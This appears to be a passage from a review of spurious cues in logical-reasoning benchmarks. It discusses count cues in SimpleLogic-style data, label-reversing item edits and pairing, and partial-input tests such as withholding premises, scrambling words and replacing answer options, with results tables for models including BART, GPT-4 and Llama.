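Generating whole proofs did not stop WP-BART from relying on cues. After training on label-first data, it scored 76.5% on rule-first items at depth 6 but correctly labelled only about 3% of the True ones. Nearly all its correct answers were False, which was the label for most of these items.

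Single steps seem to work because the number of rules doesn't help much in choosing which rule applies next. It could still bias the final True or False answer, but by then the checker has updated the list of facts, and BART mainly has to see whether the query is on it. Single steps also differed from whole proofs in other ways. Splitting the proofs into steps produced almost four million training examples, and the steps ran forward from the facts, while the whole proofs ran backward from the query. The near-perfect score also measures BART and the checker together.

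The few remaining errors had different causes. BART sometimes replaced a word with a synonym, writing "courageous" for "fearless" or counting a proof of "adorable" as a proof of "cute". It also occasionally treated the conclusion of the last rule as a fact, apparently because the facts came right after the rules in the input. Enström and colleagues suggest shuffling the parts of the input during training to prevent this.

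### Editing an item to reverse its label

To weaken a count cue without discarding items, *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) pairs each item with another that has nearly the same counts and the opposite label.

Suppose an item has the fact A, the rules "If A then B" and "If B then C", and the query C. Replacing the second rule with "If E then C", where nothing proves E, makes the item False. It still has two rules of the same length, and C is still the conclusion of one of them. The method also turns False items into True ones by adding a rule that completes a proof and removing another rule with the same conclusion.

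Rule-first items often have several proofs of the query, so removing one rule or fact may not break them all. The program then keeps removing rules or facts for up to 100 rounds, usually adding a replacement each time. It chooses removals that preserve as much depth as possible, so that the edited item is not conspicuously simple.

Vompa and Tammet also changed how they balanced depth. The original method measured the depth of False items by searching backward from the query. In many of these items, few conclusions followed from the facts, so the number of forward steps helped predict the label. The new version balances False items by the number of rounds of forward inference needed before nothing new follows.

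The next table gives the correlation of several features with the label, where 0 means no linear relationship. "After" refers to the original and edited items combined.

| Feature | Rule-first, before | Rule-first, after | Label-first, before | Label-first, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | 0.019 | 0.416 | 0.004 |
| Number of facts | 0.123 | 0.030 | −0.171 | 0.001 |
| Branching factor | 0.082 | −0.021 | 0.102 | −0.003 |
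| Rules per fact | −0.139 | −0.100 | 0.437 | 0.003 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | 0.131 | 0.090 | −0.022 |
| Total mentions of the query | 0.431 | 0.078 | −0.068 | −0.026 |

The label-first correlations almost disappear. In the rule-first data, the number of rules that conclude the query remains a weak cue. The share of the variation in the labels that this number explains in a linear fit (the squared correlation) falls from 24% to 1.7%.

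Part of this success comes from opposite correlations in the original and edited items cancelling out. Among the edited rule-first items alone, the correlation between the number of rules and the label is −0.247, the reverse of the original cue. A model that could tell edited items from originals could therefore still use the number of rules to predict the label in each group. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge this risk, which one could measure by training a classifier to separate the two groups.

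They then trained small 8-layer transformers on rule-first data and tested them on label-first problems. With the same number of training items, adding the edited partners raised accuracy from 76.9% to 85.1% on problems of up to six steps, and from 54.5% to 61.9% on problems of seven to twelve. Only the gain on the longer problems is statistically significant, as the gain on the shorter ones varied too much between the three training runs.

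These models had also learned from written proof steps. A basic version trained only on final answers scored 87.9% on ordinary rule-first items, but only 55.7% when its training data included the edited partners. The first score may have depended heavily on the cues, or the near-identical pairs may have made the task too hard to learn. Letting the model use the whole problem when processing each part reduced the loss to about six points (89.2% to 83.3%), so the task could be learned from answers alone. The generator had randomised the order of the rules and facts, so an order cue did not contribute to the 87.9% score.

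### How many of these cues a builder can remove

Zhang and colleagues call such cues inherent in logical reasoning. Monotonicity supports this claim only for comparisons between an item and the same item with something added, because unrelated items can differ in many other ways. In Vompa and Tammet's label-first data, items with more facts are less often True, contrary to the simple argument that more facts make a statement easier to prove. Their rule-first data show a slight positive correlation between branching factor and True, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that True was less likely when the branching factor was high. Logic makes some relationship between size and provability likely, but the sampling method affects its strength and can reverse its direction.

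Removing these cues is inefficient when a builder generates items independently and discards the surplus, but designing items in pairs can avoid much of the waste. Suppose the premises are A, "If A then B" and "If C then D". Asking about B gives a True item and asking about D gives a False one. Both items have the same premises, so no feature of the premises alone can distinguish them, nor can any combination of features, even one nobody has thought of. If every set of premises in a dataset comes with equal numbers of True and False queries, the number of rules, the number of facts and the branching factor all become useless as cues.

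Sanyal and colleagues used a version of this idea to balance the labels within each set of premises. They could balance True and False directly because their items allow negation. For Unknown, they had to generate extra sets and discard those with a skewed mix of labels, so the method saved only some of the work.

Pairing cannot use a set of premises that proves every possible query, and it leaves cues that connect the query to the premises. In random data, a provable statement tends to be the conclusion of more rules than an unprovable one, although in the small example B and D are each the conclusion of one rule. This cue is also the strongest of the listed cues that survive in Vompa and Tammet's rule-first data.

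Benchmark builders cannot remove every feature that predicts the label, because the premises and the query together determine it. One excellent predictor, for example, is whether the facts already meet all the conditions of a rule that concludes the query, and checking this is a step of real deduction. Builders can more realistically aim to remove the features that a reader could use without doing any deduction. By that standard, the claim that the cues cannot all be removed seems too strong for counts, which pairing eliminates as cues. The claim is more plausible for partial matches between the query and the rules, because it is hard to say whether using them counts as reasoning.

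### General models that never trained on SimpleLogic

BERT and BART learned these cues from hundreds of thousands of labelled items. A general-purpose model that has never seen the dataset has had no chance to learn that the answer to a problem with 80 rules is usually True.

Vompa and Tammet also tested open models with about 30 billion parameters, giving each model one worked example. When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy on label-first problems fell to about 50% from depth 2 onward. If the rule counts of True and False items follow bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.416 would let a cut-off on rule count classify about two-thirds of those items correctly. So the models were probably not using the number of rules, or not in a way that helped. When Qwen 3 30B wrote out its steps, it scored above 90% on both kinds of data, without a collapse like BERT's.

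Larger problems can push general models toward answering False. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on problems in Prolog, a programming language based on facts and rules. A typical problem grows from no rules and 2 facts at depth 0 to 95 rules and 268 facts at depth 10. As problems grow, accuracy falls more sharply on provable queries than on unprovable ones. A model that treated many rules as a sign of True would lose more accuracy on the unprovable queries.

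Juran and colleagues found a similar tendency in problems where every proof must include a known number of steps. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, fell from 89% with one to three necessary steps to 10% with 13 or more. When it erred, it answered that the query was undecided. Problem size did not fully explain the drop, because accuracy also fell among problems with fewer than 15 premises, from 58% with up to seven steps to 17% with 13 or more. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by contrast, solved all the problems whose queries were provable or refutable.

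A default answer can raise a general model's score even when the items contain no cue, as happened in the satisfiability tests in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*. Adding a statement to these problems can only rule out solutions, so larger problems should be unsatisfiable more often, other things being equal. Yet Llama-3.3-70B answered "satisfiable" on 88.3% of the unsatisfiable problems. On one family of satisfiable problems with ten statements, it labeled every problem correctly but gave a valid solution only 1.7% of the time. Each generator produces problems with only one label, so a model that favors one answer can score perfectly on one family and almost zero on another.

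A model can also benefit from spurious cues in a benchmark it was not trained on, because a cue learned from one dataset can predict answers in another. Juran and colleagues trained small models on generated logic problems and tested them on ProofWriter, where 96% of the refuted queries contain a negation but only 7% of the proved ones do. Answering from the negation alone scores 94.5%. At every Qwen model size, a conventional training set produced better ProofWriter scores than their own mixture, even though neither contained ProofWriter items. Their mixture did better on the 22 test problems where the negation pointed to the wrong answer. Developers now train models on generated logic problems, so a general model may have learned such cues from data that resemble a benchmark it was never trained on.

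## Answering with the premises removed or scrambled

An evaluator can look for cues that survive shuffling by withholding the premises in a partial-input test. Without premises, nothing entails the query, so accuracy above chance must have another source, which may be general knowledge, the wording of the query or answer options, or benchmark items memorized during training.

Other tests keep the premises but garble them, or change the answer options. Each change removes something different, and a model that deduces its answers should respond to each in its own way:

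| Change | Removes | Keeps | Expected of a model that deduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder whole premises | Premise order | Every sentence, the query, the options | Same answers |
| Withhold the premises | All the evidence | The query, the options, general knowledge | Accuracy near chance |
| Scramble the words in each premise | Grammar, such as who did what to whom | The vocabulary and its overlap with the query | Much lower accuracy |
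| Shuffle the answer options | The position of the right option | The premises, the question, the options' wording | Same answers |
| Replace the right option with "none of the others" | The wording of the right option | The premises, the question, the wrong options | The new option |

Stable accuracy is therefore a good sign when whole premises move and a bad sign when the words inside them do.

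### Five benchmarks without their premises

Chen and colleagues ran a partial-input test on JustLogic and four other benchmarks. They gave GPT-4 the questions and answer options without the premises, along with a few examples, and told it to use the knowledge it had. They then repeated the test with Llama3-70B:

| Benchmark | Written by | Chance | GPT-4 | Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | People | 25.0% | 52.1% | 48.3% |
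| FOLIO | People | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| ProofWriter | Program | 33.3% | 37.0% | 24.7% |
| CLUTRR | Program | 6.3% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| JustLogic | Program | 33.3% | 33.7% | 39.0% |

Nearly all these percentages could come from a sample of 300 questions per benchmark, which would give a score on three-option questions a margin of error of about five points. Both models scored far above chance on LogiQA 2.0 and more modestly above it on FOLIO. GPT-4's scores on the three generated benchmarks are consistent with guessing. Llama3-70B scored clearly above chance on CLUTRR, narrowly above it on JustLogic and well below it on ProofWriter.

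"Chance" here means guessing each option equally often. On JustLogic, always answering "Uncertain" scores 35.0%, and Llama3-70B's score of 39.0% is within the margin of error of that baseline.

Chen and colleagues suggest that Llama3-70B may have used prior knowledge on JustLogic despite instructions not to. But the prompt they print for this test instructs the model to use its knowledge.

The prompt also said that there should be roughly an equal proportion of each option. This could discourage a model from falling back on one answer, such as Uncertain, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test without it. The table gives the distance from chance in percentage points, ignoring direction:

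| Benchmark | GPT-4, with instruction | GPT-4, without | Llama3-70B, with instruction | Llama3-70B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | 27.1 | 25.4 | 23.3 | 25.0 |
| FOLIO | 6.7 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 8.1 |
| ProofWriter | 3.7 | 2.7 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| CLUTRR | 2.0 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 9.7 |
| JustLogic | 0.4 | 2.7 | 5.7 | 4.4 |

The later runs used different versions of the models, which accounts for some of the changes. When Chen and colleagues compared the two prompts on the same versions, the distance from chance rose or fell by at most 3.5 points. Of the ten differences, only the one for Llama3-70B on LogiQA 2.0 was significant after correction. The instruction does affect the ranking, because without it GPT-4 is closer to chance on CLUTRR than on JustLogic. The large gap between LogiQA 2.0 and the generated benchmarks remains.

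### Why human-written questions leak more

People tend to make right answers agree with reality, and the wrong answers in exam questions can also contain clues. Without its passage, a LogiQA 2.0 question still has four options, three of which someone wrote to be wrong. A model may be able to spot an implausible or badly matched option without knowing anything about the topic, so the 27-point surplus may not come entirely from real-world knowledge.

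A model can't use general knowledge to answer a generated query such as "Gary is not red", because Gary does not exist outside the item. Names may still give a little information about the answer. Most English words for family relations are gendered, so a model that recognises Lorraine as a woman's name can rule out about half of CLUTRR's 16 relations. Guessing among the remaining eight would score 12.5%, close to Llama3-70B's 11.7%.

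Chen and colleagues argue that knowledge is little help with JustLogic's sentences because the generator sets their truth at random, but the random choice favors true sentences. The database sentences are true, and the generator negates its conclusion only 30% of the time, so a True query usually states a real fact and a False query usually denies one. Someone who judged every query by the facts and never answered Uncertain would call negated queries False and all others True. That rule scores about 46.6%, as calculated earlier. GPT-4 scored far below this with either prompt, so the test does not show how much knowledge could help.

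### Prompted tests miss what trained tests find

A model trained on incomplete items, as in the 2018 hypothesis-only studies, can learn patterns in the dataset that a prompted model misses. This is why the classifier trained on JustLogic's queries did far better than GPT-4. ProofWriter also appeared to have fairly few spurious cues in the prompted test, even though Juran and colleagues found a strong negation cue in it.

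In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 41% on held-out items from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic knowledge where chance is 10%. When they only prompted the model, without this training, it scored 23%.

Filtering a benchmark with prompted models can give false reassurance. GoldenSwag is a subset of the sentence-completion benchmark HellaSwag, whose builders chose it partly to make answering from the options harder. Prompted models scored lower on GoldenSwag, but the trained model from Chandak and colleagues reached 93% on it, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

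Larger models also beat chance through prompting alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options from three knowledge benchmarks without the questions. All of the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Reasoning before answering helped in 15 of 36 model-benchmark pairs, and in at least 25 when the models also had the question.

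The models' written reasoning suggests that some of this success is legitimate. They sometimes picked the odd one out, but more often they recalled facts, eliminated false options or tried to work out the missing question. When they guessed an ARC item's question and then answered correctly, the guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered incorrectly. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success without the question is not always a flaw. That conclusion is reasonable for a test of science knowledge but less reassuring for a test of deduction, where a model that reconstructed the premises would still avoid the task of reasoning from the given ones.

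The same problem affects tests that combine text and images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) withheld the images from six benchmarks and asked the questions as if the images were there. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. This ratio somewhat overstates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. A model that scores 50% on four-option questions with the images, and guesses at random without them, would still keep half its accuracy.

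The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell markedly, although it had the same information about the question. A score from a single prompt is therefore a poor estimate of how much the incomplete item reveals about the answer.

### Telling a model not to reason

In *DivLogicEval*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the premises but asked GPT-3.5 to "answer correctly without performing any logical reasoning". They tested it on ReClor, LogiQA 2.0 and their own benchmark, DivLogicEval, whose questions are generated by a program from logical formulas and filled with unrelated everyday sentences. Questions in all three have four answer options.

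The table gives ordinary accuracy and a stricter measure, which credits a question only if the model answers it correctly with the options in all four rotations:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original prompt | Accuracy, told not to reason | All four rotations, original prompt | All four rotations, told not to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | 57.3% | 59.8% | 32.1% | 35.0% |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 51.9% | 53.2% | 15.9% | 20.7% |
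| DivLogicEval | 32.2% | 28.6% | 6.3% | 5.2% |

(For DivLogicEval, the published table lists the last two figures under a more lenient measure. It seems to have swapped two rows, since the lenient score can never be lower than the strict one.)

Chung and colleagues see these results as support for their view that DivLogicEval depends more on logical reasoning than ReClor and LogiQA 2.0 do, but the accuracy differences are small. If they used the full test sets, the gain on ReClor is a net 25 questions out of 1,000, which is statistically significant only if no more than about 160 answers changed between right and wrong. The gain on LogiQA 2.0 is about 19 questions out of 1,470, which is significant only if no more than about 95 answers changed. Accuracy can vary about as much between repeated runs of the same setup. Gemini Pro scored between 30.0% and 32.4% in five such runs on DivLogicEval.

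It is also impossible to tell whether GPT-3.5 followed the instruction. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have reduced its logical reasoning without eliminating it. The instruction may also have changed something else, such as the length of the answers. GPT-3.5's normal score on DivLogicEval was only seven points above chance, which left little room for a drop.

Withholding the premises prevents the model from using them, so it is a cleaner test than the instruction, which leaves both the premises and every spurious cue in place. At most, the experiment suggests that this old model's scores on ReClor and LogiQA 2.0 did not depend on asking it for logical reasoning. Repeating the experiment on a current model with an adjustable reasoning setting would at least let the evaluator check how much reasoning the model did.

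### Scrambling the words inside each fact

Scrambling the words within a premise alters its meaning, unlike reordering whole premises. For example, "Lions chase zebras" can become "zebras chase Lions" or "chase zebras Lions". In *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024) applied this scrambling to questions that require two linked facts. They tested Llama 2 and Flan-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, after showing them three intact examples.

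On QASC, a multiple-choice science dataset, scrambling both facts hardly changed accuracy. Llama 2 13B scored 90% with intact facts and 55% with none, so the facts helped it, though their grammar apparently did not. Flan-T5 scored 97% and 79%, but its developers had trained it on QASC.

The second dataset, Bamboogle, has no answer options, and both models did badly on it without the facts. Mehrafarin and colleagues scored the answers by their word overlap with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also made a version in which they turned the names, dates and numbers that served as answers into gibberish:

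| Bamboogle version | Llama 2 13B | Flan-T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| No facts | 6 | 22 |
| Intact facts | 74 | 96 |
| Scrambled facts | 63 | 77 |
| Intact facts, gibberish answers | 49 | 97 |
| Scrambled facts, gibberish answers | 10 | 59 |

Scrambling the original facts lowered the two models' scores by 11 and 19 points, which is not negligible, though Mehrafarin and colleagues call the effect minimal. Still, both models did far better with scrambled facts than with none. A model can answer a question that begins with "When" by finding the only date, wherever it appears. Turning the dates and names into gibberish prevents this, and scrambling then lowered each model's score by nearly 40 points. Flan-T5 scored 95 when given only the second fact, which usually contains the answer, so it could often answer without linking the two facts.

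A model might instead restore the word order internally and then reason normally. When Mehrafarin and colleagues asked the models to unscramble the facts, Llama 2 succeeded 10% of the time and Flan-T5 21%. Full restoration is therefore unlikely, but a model may need to recover only one relation to answer, and the question contains hints about which one. The models are also old and fairly small. A stronger model might unscramble most short facts, in which case high accuracy on them would no longer suggest that it relies on spurious cues.

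### Shuffling and replacing the answer options

Bao, Gendron and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Language Models*, modified the multiple-choice benchmarks ReClor, LogiQA and LogiQA 2.0 to make ReClor-plus, LogiQA-plus and LogiQAv2-plus. One modification shuffles the answer options to check whether a model has memorised the position of the right one. Another replaces the right option with "none of the other options is correct" to catch models that pick whatever looks right. Both leave the premises unchanged.

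| Model | Benchmark | Original | Options shuffled | Right option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ReClor | 57.0% | 57.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | LogiQA | 37.6% | 39.5% | 24.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | LogiQA 2.0 | 50.9% | 27.0% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4 | ReClor | 87.4% | 84.1% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4 | LogiQA | 43.2% | 52.8% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4 | LogiQA 2.0 | 52.3% | 26.2% | 17.3% |
| AMR-LDA | ReClor | 81.2% | 81.2% | 33.6% |
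| AMR-LDA | LogiQA | 42.7% | 43.0% | 17.2% |
| AMR-LDA | LogiQA 2.0 | 69.9% | 69.8% | 14.4% |

AMR-LDA is a smaller model fine-tuned on each benchmark. It scores every option separately, so the order of the options can hardly change its answer, however it computes the scores.

The two GPT models fell to about chance on LogiQA 2.0 when the answer options were shuffled. Memorised answer positions are an odd explanation, because Bao and colleagues believe this is the one benchmark the models had not seen in training. A mistake in matching the models' answer letters to the shuffled options would also produce scores near 25%. Unless that mistake is ruled out, these two results are weak evidence about the models.

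Replacing the right option caused much larger drops, and GPT-4 fell below chance on all three benchmarks. It evidently chose plausible wrong options over "none". This may be a failure to reject wrong answers, but many exam questions ask which option *best* supports or weakens an argument, so when the best option is removed, the next best may be a defensible choice.

The replacement also creates a perfect spurious cue, because the "none" option is right in every item. A model trained on such items can learn to choose that option without reading the premises. Bao and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small open model, on LogiQA 2.0 data in which half the items had shuffled options and a replaced answer. The model then scored 79.2% on test items altered in the same way, but 21.0% on items with only the options shuffled. This gap suggests that it had mostly learned the cue, although Bao and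 colleagues regard such training as a way to improve robustness.

### Does a model use the route that exists?

A model that scores above chance without the premises may still use them when they are provided.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether natural language inference models ignore the premise. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI, where it scored 70% with only the hypothesis and 91% with the premise and hypothesis together. They then took items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the label changed.

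One hypothesis reads "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise puts the girl in a lush green field and so contradicts the hypothesis. The edited premise has an ox carrying her through the Sahara and so entails it. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give the old label to both versions.

The model trained on both sentences got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right. Srikanth and Rudinger say that its accuracy was consistently above 70%, but their results show only 42% when an edit changed the label from neutral to entailment. The model seems to have used the premise in most cases and relied on the hypothesis in some.

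The same kind of edit works for logic problems. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (2026) replaces a term in one premise with an invented word and checks whether the model's written reasoning changes to match. In one problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the new word, writing that "zqfumpuses are falpuses" and concluding that Yuki is a falpus. This is better evidence that the model's reasoning used that premise than any score obtained by withholding it.

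### Cues that need both the premises and the query

A partial-input score at chance can also mislead. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed an extreme case by adding a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The pair of code words gives away the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
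| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so a single code word gives no information about the label. A model that sees both halves of the item can look up the label from the two code words and score 100% without understanding either sentence. The overlap between query and paragraph in JustLogic is a naturally occurring cue that a model can use only if it sees both halves.

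Feng and colleagues found a weaker spurious cue in SNLI. A BERT model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so the model solved about 15% of the items it had got wrong without the noun. In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". The most similar training examples with that noun described children smiling at a camera and were labeled contradiction. A person given only "camera" would have no reason to say that the boy wasn't crying.

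Evaluators can search for such cues by giving a model the query and a fragment of the premises too small to support a deduction, but the fragment has to contain the cue. For JustLogic, a list of all the sentences mentioned in the paragraph, without the words that connect them, would expose the overlap, while a single noun might miss much of it.
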